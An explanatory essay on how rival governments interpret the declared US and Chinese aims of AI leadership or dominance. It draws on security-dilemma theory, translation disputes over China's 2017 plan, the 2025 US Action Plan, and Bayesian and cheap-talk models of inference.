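# Declared national aims of AI dominance and how rival governments read them

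## Why a government's stated aims for AI matter to its rivals

The United States and China have both declared how far ahead they want to be in artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" on the opening page of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). China's State Council gave the country until 2030 to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Each is a declared aim, meaning a goal that a government states in an official document or through an authorised speaker.

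A defence planner in Beijing reading a stated American aim, or one in Washington reading a Chinese one, has to judge what the other government wants. It may want to sell more software, to get its own ministries working behind a budget, or to gain the power to tell other countries what they can buy and build. The planner also has to judge how much of the wording is padding. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* describes the 2017 plan as full of vague and grandiose ambitions, which it considers typical of such documents, but still finds real signals in it. The planner then advises ministers to wait, build more, cut the other side off from something it needs, or talk. Mistaking a boast for a plan to dominate may start a contest that neither country wanted, while dismissing a real plan as a boast may mean finding out too late to do much about it.

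### Leadership, dominance and hegemony

Official documents use these words loosely, but the distinctions between them matter. AI leadership means being ahead of others in AI capability, industry or adoption, and doesn't imply control over anyone. The White House uses the term in this sense on the Action Plan's website, which describes America as the current global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. Wang Zhigang, then China's vice minister of science and technology, was also talking about leadership when he told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the 2017 plan was a major step towards making the country a global leader in science and technology (*AI development plan shows China's vision*, 2017).

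AI dominance is a lead that others cannot contest, either because it is too large or because too many of them have come to depend on it. In a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026), the chairmen of two US House committees fear that China could gain a lead through dependence. Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the chairmen see this as a deliberate state strategy to expand global dependence. They cite the precedent of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked. Removing such equipment, the chairmen write, takes years and costs billions of dollars. The lead they worry about is in adoption. They rate the Chinese models as near the frontier of performance, and the Huawei case suggests that may be enough for customers to adopt them.

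A state acts as a hegemon when it uses superior power to set other states' choices, by denying them inputs, attaching conditions to access, imposing rules or coercing them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres in other countries that hold American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. The department said the rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power abroad. That purpose may be entirely defensive, but the rule still lets the US government set conditions for data centres in Malaysia, whose operators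 must identify their end users if they serve companies from the listed countries.

"Hegemony" describes a country's conduct, whatever its motive. A country can behave hegemonically out of fear, and it can lead for decades without using its lead against anyone. This is largely why the planner has trouble with the word "dominance", which could refer to market share or to Malaysia's position under the November rule.

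### Counting chips and guessing at aims

Governments spend heavily on measuring what other states could do (their capabilities), as distinct from what they would choose to do (their intentions). The 2025 Action Plan, for example, directs American agencies to collect intelligence on foreign projects working on the most capable AI systems, and to keep comparing how far rivals' national security establishments have adopted AI tools.

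Even if a planner knew exactly how many advanced chips a rival had, the number would not show what they were for. The political scientist Robert Jervis collected older versions of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he quotes a French foreign minister from the disarmament talks between the world wars. The minister argued that any weapon can serve attack or defence, so the only way to find out which is to inquire into the intentions of the country that holds it.

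Statesmen have tried to get round this problem by asking whether a rival wants more arms than it needs for defence. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defence, the British prime minister replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. Chamberlain's inference was sound. But a Japanese spokesman had reasoned in much the same way at the London naval conference of 1930, where Japan wanted 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers and the Americans would allow only 60. He said that American insistence on the difference looked like an attempt to keep open the possibility of attack. Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. The method is weaker still for AI, because there is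 no agreed figure for how much computing power a country needs for defence.

Intentions also change. Jervis points out that leaders who sincerely accept the existing order cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to accept it later. For example, President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on returning to office less than fifteen months later. A planner in Beijing who had correctly understood American policy in 2024 would have had to reassess it in 2025.

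### The security dilemma

The American political scientist John Herz named the wider problem the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living alongside each other with no higher authority over them have reason to fear attack, subjection, domination or annihilation, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. The accumulation continues even if no group is greedy, because none ever feels entirely safe. The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time and, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome the mutual suspicion behind it.

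A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond and all may end up worse off. Jervis wrote that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer "decrease the security of others". He contrasts this with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. It therefore threatened German colonies and trade, whether or not Britain meant it to.

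The dilemma's first condition is that no authority stands above states. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No court or police force can hold either government to that agreement, so if one keeps it and the other cheats, the one that kept it bears the loss alone.

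Uncertainty about intentions matters just as much. Jervis notes that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed, because neither doubted what the other's weapons were for.

Finally, the dilemma depends on protective measures also being useful for attack. Where they are not, it nearly disappears. A line of forts with fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's land, so a state that relied on one would pose little threat. Few weapons are so clearly defensive. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

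Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees much the same pattern in the AI rivalry. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) lists the lack of a binding treaty, mutual suspicion, and American restrictions that Washington justifies on national security grounds and China views as an effort to contain it and preserve American hegemony.

The security dilemma becomes a spiral when each side reads the other's defensive response as hostile and answers it in turn. Jervis's best illustration comes from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to the law against burglary, which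 only burglars need fear. On this reasoning, Washington would take any Soviet objection to the treaty as evidence of guilt rather than fear.

All of this assumes that the rival is a security-seeking state (Jervis says "status-quo power"), one that would accept the existing order if it felt safe. An expansionist state would seek control over others even if it felt safe, so the opposite advice applies to it. Restraint that would calm a frightened government gives an expansionist one time and room, which it will use. Britain in the 1930s is the standard case. Many in Britain believed that needless hostility had caused the First World War, and they were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. In Jervis's judgement, the resulting policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but it "helped destroy Europe".

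The two types of state often behave too similarly to tell apart. A state that depends on imports may try to control the places its supplies come from only because no international authority can guarantee that they will keep arriving. Jervis partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War this way, though the motive would have mattered little to Japan's neighbours. A planner therefore cannot be sure which type of state a rival is, even when its conduct is plainly hegemonic, such as denying chips to others.

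### Why AI fits awkwardly

Jervis and the statesmen he quotes were arguing about fleets, forts and tanks. AI differs from these in ways that mostly make the planner's job harder.

AI is general-purpose. The 2017 plan lists manufacturing, medicine, cities, agriculture and national defence as uses for it, and calls for civilian and military researchers to share results with each other. The 2025 Action Plan likewise expects the largest AI ecosystem to bring both economic and military benefits. Jervis writes that states are more alarmed by a rival's new railway or port if it has no commercial value, because then only a military reason remains. Nearly every data centre has commercial value, so this rough test can't help a planner judge whether one is a threat. Jervis also expected peaceful states to get some warning, since an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, which usually takes time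 and is hard to hide. A government that switched an existing civilian data centre to military work might give very little warning.

Unlike warships, AI also belongs largely to private companies. The American plan calls for Washington to create the conditions for "private-sector-led innovation", and the Chinese one gives companies the primary role in choosing technical approaches while the state plans, guides and regulates. Each government therefore depends on companies to achieve its declared aim. Companies have their own reasons for what they do, so when one opens a new computing centre, a foreign observer may struggle to tell whether it is carrying out a national strategy or serving its customers. Companies can also work against government policy. Tang describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that authorities suspect of diverting advanced chips designed by the American company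 Nvidia to China in breach of US export controls.

The same case shows how hard AI is to count, so a planner is unlikely to have the exact figure supposed earlier. Singapore has investigated whether servers shipped to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Megaspeed also sells computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. These chips never enter China, so a count by location would miss what they add to Chinese developers' capabilities. Software is harder still to count. The House chairmen concede that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track even within the American economy.

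Even accurate figures can support different conclusions. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He also said that China was "probably many years behind". But China might also order few H200s if its own chips had become good enough. Because planners can learn so little about a rival's purpose from its hardware, they have more reason to study what its government says it wants.

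### Timeline

- **May 2016:** China's government publishes a three-year AI plan, which a Georgetown University centre later translates as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*.
- **20 July 2017:** China's State Council releases the 2017 plan.
- **October 2022:** The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, in rules that it tightens a year later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.
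- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the 2025 Action Plan.
- **15 January 2026:** The Federal Register (2026) carries an American rule that sets conditions on chip sales to China, including a cap on volume.
- **13–15 May 2026:** Trump makes a state visit to China, the subject of Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).
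- **26 September 2026:** After a summit in Washington, both governments announce a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- **16 November 2026:** The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to American chips through data centres in third countries.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where they set out the contrasting positions described in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

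## What the American and Chinese documents say, and for whom

Most official statements about leading or dominating AI come from documents that governments write for their own officials. China's State Council addressed its 2017 plan to provincial governments and ministries, and the American 2025 Action Plan assigns tasks to agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission. To judge how far a statement commits the government, a foreign planner needs to know who wrote it, who has to act on it, and what happens to them if they don't.

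### From leadership to dominance in Washington

In February 2019, during Trump's first term, the White House launched the American AI Initiative with an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which must follow it as far as the law and their budgets allow. It does not bind foreign governments, and the next president can cancel it. Although its aim was large, the 2019 order gave agencies the modest instruction to treat AI as a research priority.

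Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set a more demanding goal in a speech in September 2022. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced chips. Unlike a two-generation lead, the largest possible lead is a goal that a government can never know it has reached, and it can pursue that goal by slowing its rival as well as by advancing faster itself. The speech had no legal force, though export controls on advanced chips followed three weeks later.

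Trump's second administration made "dominance" the official word. Executive Order 14179, signed by Trump in January 2025, is titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", but the White House's 2025 Action Plan describes it as a call for America to retain dominance. The drafters seem to treat the two words as synonyms, so an outsider can't assume they chose the stronger one with much care. The order mainly told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to write an action plan.

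### The 2025 Action Plan

Three presidential advisers signed the plan: Michael Kratsios for science and technology, David Sacks for AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio for national security. The plan groups more than 90 recommended actions into three "pillars". One promotes innovation, mostly by removing regulation and getting more organisations to use AI. Another covers data centres, chip factories and the electricity to run them, and the last covers diplomacy and security.

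The introduction bases much of its case for racing on the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards", but it offers no evidence for this. The claim could simply mean that when customers adopt the most popular product, they adopt its technical standards too. A foreign government could also read it as an announcement that Washington intends to write the rules everyone else must follow.

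The introduction then compares AI to the space race, which America won. That race had a recognisable finishing line once Washington decided to put a man on the Moon. The introduction does not define one for AI, so neither American nor Chinese officials could tell from it what would count as victory or when the race would end.

Although the plan presents AI as a race, it rarely names China. The introduction mentions only "competitors" and "malicious actors". The plan names China when it calls for a Commerce Department centre to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and when it accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The passages on export controls are clearly aimed mainly at China, but refer to "foreign adversaries" and "countries of concern". The plan's White House web page is more direct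 about electricity, contrasting America's stagnant energy capacity with China's rapidly growing grid and stating that "America's path to AI dominance" depends on reversing the trend.

The plan offers to export American hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It also calls on allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", which means selling rivals what American firms may not. If allies do backfill, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Using market access and tariffs to set other countries' trade policy is hegemonic conduct, and the plan proposes it most openly for America's allies.

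The Action Plan has little legal effect by itself. It labels every item a "recommended policy action" and usually names an agency to lead it. Many items only ask agencies to "explore" location checks on advanced chips, "evaluate" whether state AI laws interfere with the communications regulator's work, or "convene" interested parties. An agency that agrees must still issue a rule, sign a contract or spend money approved by Congress before anyone outside government has to behave differently. The November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres does bind people outside government. A planner can use the Action Plan to see which rules to expect and roughly who will write them.

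Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 bind officials even less, and they are not all consistent. The Shenzhen meeting alone produced both a rejection of global AI regulation and the reported understanding with Xi on military decisions. His most recent remark was therefore an unreliable guide for planners during those months.

### The 2017 plan's three steps

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its 2017 plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, under a notice in which it told every province, ministry and directly controlled institution to implement the plan conscientiously. The Chinese text is also marked for public release, so the State Council knew that foreigners would read it.

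The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In the translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*, they are as follows:

| By | Level of technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
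| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

In *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard*, Ma (2017) converted the final target for the core industry to about $148 billion for readers of the state-run *China Daily*. Reaching it from the 2020 figure would take growth of about 20 per cent a year for a decade. That is fast, but the yuan targets measure only the size of China's industry, not its size relative to America's.

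Only the technology goals are set relative to other countries, and they are easy to misreport. The headline of Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) puts the target date for leadership five years too early. The goal for 2025 is to reach a world-leading level in only some technologies and applications.

The plan admits that China lacked major original results, lagged developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other areas, and had far too few top researchers. This admission is consistent with the plan's grand ambition if the document is partly a request for money to close the gap.

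China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan describes AI as a new focus of rivalry between states and says that the major developed countries are using it to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security. It does not name the United States. The plan says that China's security situation has become more complex, so the country must plan for AI at the national level and build a "first-mover advantage".

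The plan has a separate section on military use. It calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for regular communication between universities, companies and the arms industry. It also encourages capable civilian researchers to take part in major defence projects. The State Council's English summary for foreign readers, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), says openly that AI should serve national defence, "including military command, equipment and drills". Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden and one of the plan's translators, thought that foreign observers gave the military passages too much weight. In the commentary that DigiChina published with the translation, he called military modernisation one goal among others, such as containing healthcare costs in an ageing country.

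The State Council's plan has more administrative machinery behind it than the American one. It puts an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology and provides for annual and mid-term assessments. Other ministries then wrote their own plans. The industry ministry produced a three-year plan with measurable targets, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents as one of several documents that flesh out the State Council's. The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) lists implementing the State Council's notice among its purposes. The goal of leading the world by 2030 can't be enforced in court, but officials who ignore the plan must answer to superiors, whose assessments come well before then.

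### "Primary", "premier" or "major" centre

The phrase that foreigners quote most from the 2017 plan is its goal for 2030, 世界主要人工智能创新中心, which means a *zhuyao* (主要) AI innovation centre of the world. Most of the phrase is easy to translate, but translators disagree about *zhuyao*.

Creemers and colleagues translated China's goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". Elsa Kania, also on that team, wrote "premier innovation center" in her part of the DigiChina commentary. "Premier" also appears in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), from the American think tank CNAS, and in Wang (2017), *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs used "the major" centre in its translation of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), and an early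 English news report used "a principal world center". The State Council's English summary says only "a global innovation center".

These versions describe different ambitions. There can be only one primary centre, so China could become it only by displacing the United States. "Premier" suggests the best, and perhaps the most prestigious. A principal or major centre could coexist with Silicon Valley indefinitely. Depending on which version they read, American planners might reasonably prepare for a contest over first place or for a strong new competitor.

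The Chinese allows all of them, though not equally well. Chinese has no articles, so the translator has to add "the" or "a", and a noun usually has the same form in the singular and plural. *Zhuyao* can mean "main", "principal" or "major". Elsewhere, the plan uses it for a single thing, in saying that AI will become the main driving force (主要动力) of industrial upgrading, and for a group, in 世界主要发达国家, which Creemers and colleagues translate as "the world's major developed countries".

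That phrase about countries is the closer match to the 2030 goal, because in both *zhuyao* comes directly after the word for "world". Nobody would translate the phrase as "the world's primary developed country". On the wording alone, then, "a major centre" is probably the best reading. "Primary" is possible, and "premier" is the hardest to defend, because the drafters could have used a plainer word for "foremost".

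Foreign alarm does not explain the stronger English versions. CGTN presumably had no wish to frighten anyone, and the DigiChina translators were specialists who warned against reading the plan as a mere ploy for world domination. The plan is ambitious even if the goal is translated as "a major centre", because the same passage calls for world-leading AI theory, technology and applications, and for China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology. But several countries can be at a world-leading level at once, and a planner who reads the 2030 goal as a bid for sole supremacy is relying heavily on the English word "the". The text is good evidence that China wanted AI leadership, but little evidence that it wanted AI dominance.

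Translation can also soften a text. In its passage on competition, the plan says that the developed countries are trying to grasp 主导权, roughly the controlling or leading role. For China it uses a milder term, 战略主动, "strategic initiative". Creemers and colleagues translate both with the word "initiative", as does the Foundation for Law and International Affairs. An English reader therefore misses that the Chinese government was accusing others of something close to seeking dominance while claiming a more defensive aim for itself. A planner would be looking for that distinction, although it proves nothing about China's real intentions, since governments usually describe themselves more kindly than their rivals.

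### China's later documents

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan is nonbinding and addressed mostly to a foreign audience. It calls on governments to cooperate on AI safety and standards and to help developing countries benefit from the technology.

A month later the State Council issued guidance to lower levels of government, called "opinions", on "AI Plus", a domestic policy of putting AI to work across the economy and government. The opinions set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, according to China Brief (2025), a publication of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Futurism's *AI With Chinese Characteristics* gives the 2030 target as a 90 per cent usage rate, which would make AI a kind of infrastructure. By 2035 AI is supposed to have brought China into a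 new phase of economic and social development. China could meet these targets without being ahead of any other country, because they measure how widely people use AI rather than who has the best AI.

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" in support of leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

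The AI chapters of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, are mostly practical. They cover computing power, algorithms and data, then the use of AI in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. They call for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, and for hardware and software that China controls itself. The opening chapters are sharper in tone. They warn that hegemony and power politics pose a growing threat, and call for China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", almost the same phrase as in 2017. For science and technology generally, the *Outline* aims for a "leading or co-leading position" in more fields. The term "co-leading", like "a major centre", allows for other countries to hold a similar position.

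China's five-year plan sets no binding headline target for AI. The plan divides its headline indicators into "binding" and "anticipatory" ones. Higher authorities divide up and assign responsibility for meeting the binding ones, while for the others the government undertakes to create favourable conditions. No indicator measures AI directly. The nearest are research spending, which should grow by more than 7 per cent a year, and the share of core digital industries in the economy, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent. Both are anticipatory, whereas the indicators for grain capacity, air quality and forest cover are binding.

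But governors have other reasons to care about the plan's aims. The plan requires provinces to submit their own development plans to the central authorities, who check that they fit the national one. Provinces must also report their progress to the Party's Central Committee. The national plan gives its major projects priority for land and funding. An aim labelled "anticipatory" may therefore direct more money than that label suggests.

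The plan also uses a term that translators disagree about, 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese equivalent of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In English, AGI generally means a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and several American companies say they are trying to build one. Two contributors to the DigiChina forum translate the same passage of the plan differently. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, reads it as a call to explore the development of AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, prefers "general-purpose AI", because the Chinese term emphasises how many uses a system has, while American definitions stress its resemblance to human intelligence. Costigan also notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI. China Brief had concluded from the 2025 documents that Beijing regards AGI as a lever of international power.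 The five-year plan offers little support for that view, only one phrase about "exploring pathways" in a long passage on making models and algorithms more efficient.

Chorzempa finds the American and Chinese plans more alike than their reputations suggest. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, and both favour faster development, wider use and open-source models. The Chinese plan uses military metaphors, such as storming "heavily fortified positions", which can sound as combative as anything in the American text. Chorzempa sees the biggest difference in the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to organise computing power, data and the supply of chips so that China no longer depends on the United States.

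### Who the documents are for

In China, much of the audience for these documents is inside the government. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* attributes the 2017 plan to experts from across the bureaucracy, but in the original DigiChina commentary, Triolo and Graham Webster described it as "clearly driven" by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the officials around it. They described the ministry as waning. The plan links AI to almost every other major science programme, and the new implementation office went to that ministry. Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus. He thought some of its phrases were there only to placate parts of a bureaucracy that has to reach consensus. A foreign planner who reads every clause as national strategy will sometimes misread a phrase included to satisfy another department.

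Provincial and city governments read such plans as a guide to what Beijing will reward. Sheehan (2018) argued in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* that what mattered most about the 2017 plan was its messy implementation across 31 provinces and hundreds of cities, which Western coverage of the headline targets had largely missed. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the 2026 DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking the power supply or whether anyone needed them. The new five-year plan calls for "orderly" construction instead. A foreign analyst counting those data centres could easily have mistaken local efforts to meet targets for a coordinated national build-up.

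China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. For Chinese companies, official documents are useful as a guide to where contracts and subsidies will go. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, notes in the DigiChina forum that China's finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, without needing an order from a ministry, because public-sector customers in effect required it.

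The 2025 Action Plan also seeks the support of American companies, mostly by promising to regulate them less. It proposes reviewing federal rules that hinder AI and helping groups of companies that want to export complete AI systems.

America's AI Action Plan has a different message for voters. It promises well-paid jobs for electricians and other tradespeople, and says that AI will complement workers rather than replace them. China has no competitive national elections, but its government still wants public support. In a passage on guiding public opinion, the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan calls for publicity to make the healthy development of AI "a consensus in all of society".

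Foreign readers of the 2017 plan got several versions, even from China's own institutions. The State Council's English summary keeps the military uses but leaves out the passage on international competition, and it reduces the 2030 goal to "a global innovation center". The next day, Ma told the English readers of the state-run *China Daily* that the country "scrambles to lead the world" in AI. If Beijing had been trying to reassure foreigners with a single message, its own newspaper would probably not have published this. A simpler explanation is that a civil servant condensed a long document while a journalist looked for a lively opening sentence.

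### Race language as a domestic argument

The talk of racing may also be meant mostly for the many intended readers at home. The 2025 Action Plan offers a good deal of evidence for this, since it uses the race to justify policies that the administration's supporters wanted anyway. It calls for federal agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. It proposes removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from a federal guide to managing AI risks. On energy, it rejects "radical climate dogma" under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" Some of these measures might help American AI, but deleting a reference to climate change seems unlikely to worry Chinese officials.

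Companies have learned to argue the same way. When the White House invited comments on its forthcoming plan in early 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train its models on copyrighted material. It warned that America would lose the race to China without that freedom. The race was a useful argument for OpenAI, which would have saved a great deal of money and litigation by getting training data for free. But this doesn't show that company lobbying produced the plan's attack on regulation, since Vice President J.D. Vance had already argued in Paris in February 2025 that onerous rules could paralyse the technology.

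The Chinese ministry that gained an office from the 2017 plan had a similar interest in presenting AI as a matter of national destiny, as did provinces with technology parks to fill.

The aims may still be sincere. A finance minister who wants lower taxes before an election may also believe that lower taxes are good for the economy. Creemers was well aware of the bureaucratic padding in the 2017 plan, but he warned in DigiChina's commentary against dismissing the plan as paperwork. Officials had spent political capital on it, he wrote, and would spend considerable resources on carrying it out. Whatever its motive, a ministry that wins a larger budget by promising to lead the world in AI has to spend that budget on AI, and a rival then faces the laboratories and computing centres it pays for.

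A slogan adopted only for domestic advantage should also fade once it has served that purpose, but the aim of AI leadership has lasted in both countries. Chinese planners have returned to it repeatedly since 2017, with growing confidence. Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois told MIT FutureTech that five years ago they mainly wanted not to fall too far behind the United States, whereas now they see a real chance of becoming "a true leader". Trump's first administration, Biden's and Trump's second have all wanted America to stay ahead, although they disagreed about much else in AI policy. The record is less clear for AI dominance. The word became prominent only in Trump's second term, and the plan uses it interchangeably with "leadership", but Sullivan asked for the largest possible lead without using the word.

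## What a rival can infer from a declared aim

A security-seeking state and an expansionist one might both sincerely want to lead the world in AI, so a planner who establishes that a rival means what it says still won't know which kind of state it is. The more likely one kind is than the other to declare such an aim, the more the declaration should change the planner's mind.

### Updating on a boast

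Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a planner starts by giving a rival a 0.20 probability of being expansionist (E) and a 0.80 probability of being security-seeking (S). The rival then claims that it will dominate AI. Reading the vertical bar as "given", the rule is:

P(E | claim) = P(claim | E) × P(E) / ( P(claim | E) × P(E) + P(claim | S) × P(S) )

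Suppose there are 100 possible rivals, 20 of them expansionist and 80 security-seeking. If expansionist states declare an aim of AI dominance with probability 0.9, 18 of the 20 declare it. If security-seeking states do so with probability 0.8, 64 of the 80 declare it. Of the 82 states that declare the aim, 18 are expansionist, so a rival's declaration raises a planner's estimate of the probability that it is expansionist from 0.20 to only about 0.22.

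A planner who thinks peaceful governments make the claim with probability 0.3 will expect it from only 24 of the 80. The estimated probability that a government making the claim is expansionist then rises to 18 out of 42, or about 0.43. This is about double the other planner's estimate, though the two disagree only about how often peaceful governments make the claim.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But for the American documents, a value closer to 0.8 seems more reasonable than 0.3, because the US government uses the word "dominance" so loosely.

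Silence can also be evidence of a rival's aims. If security-seeking states make the claim with probability 0.8, then 16 of the 80 stay silent, along with 2 of the 20 expansionists. A silent rival is therefore expansionist with probability 2 in 18, or about 0.11, down from 0.20 before its silence is taken into account.

| Probability that a security-seeking state makes the claim | Belief after the claim | Belief after silence |
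|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the boast raises the planner's belief by about two percentage points, while silence lowers it by nine. Silence is stronger evidence than a boast when nearly every government boasts.

An expansionist government can make the same calculation. A sentence is easy to delete from a plan, so a government that wants its rivals to relax may delete it. The omission is therefore reassuring only while nobody is using it to deceive. If expansionist states stay silent as often as security-seeking ones, silence leaves the planner's belief that a state is expansionist at 0.20, where it started. If they stay silent half the time, more often than security-seeking states do, silence raises that belief to about 0.38.

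Hearing a claim in ten speeches is usually little more informative than hearing it in one, because officials repeat an approved line. A planner who treats each speech as fresh evidence, at 0.9 against 0.8, will go from 0.20 to about 0.45, which would be right if the speeches were independent of each other.

### When costless words still carry information

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that binds nobody. It can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows this with a model in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both.

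In a simple case of the kind they studied, an importing government knows how many advanced chips its civilian industry needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The exporting government wants to license exactly that amount, but the importer would like 0.1 more. The importer can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the exporter believed such reports, an importer that needed 0.5 would say 0.6. But it can credibly say "a little" or "a lot" if both sides understand the dividing line to be 0.3. The exporter then licenses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "a little" and 0.65 for "a lot". An importer that needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it gains nothing by lying. Importers that need less prefer the smaller licence, and importers that need more prefer the larger one.

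If the importer wants a bigger excess, the dividing line has to move down. Once the excess reaches 0.25, the line hits zero, so every importer says "a lot" and the exporter learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that in their model, a sender communicating honestly always reports only a range. They also showed that the best available communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences converge.

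A planner most needs to know whether the other state is expansionist, and on that question the two sides' preferences are almost completely opposed, because an expansionist state wants its rival to relax when the rival should be on guard. A bare assurance of peaceful intent is therefore worth almost nothing as evidence. A declared aim of dominance is harder to explain, because it makes the government look worse abroad, and a government with hostile plans would seem to have every reason to keep quiet.

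*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) explains how such statements can inform a rival. States that come to see another as hostile often realign their alliances, build arms, mobilise troops or even strike first. Making a threat does a government no harm in itself, but these responses do. A government that cares little about an issue therefore has good reason not to make threats over it, and when a government does make one, its rival can infer that it cares enough to accept the consequences.

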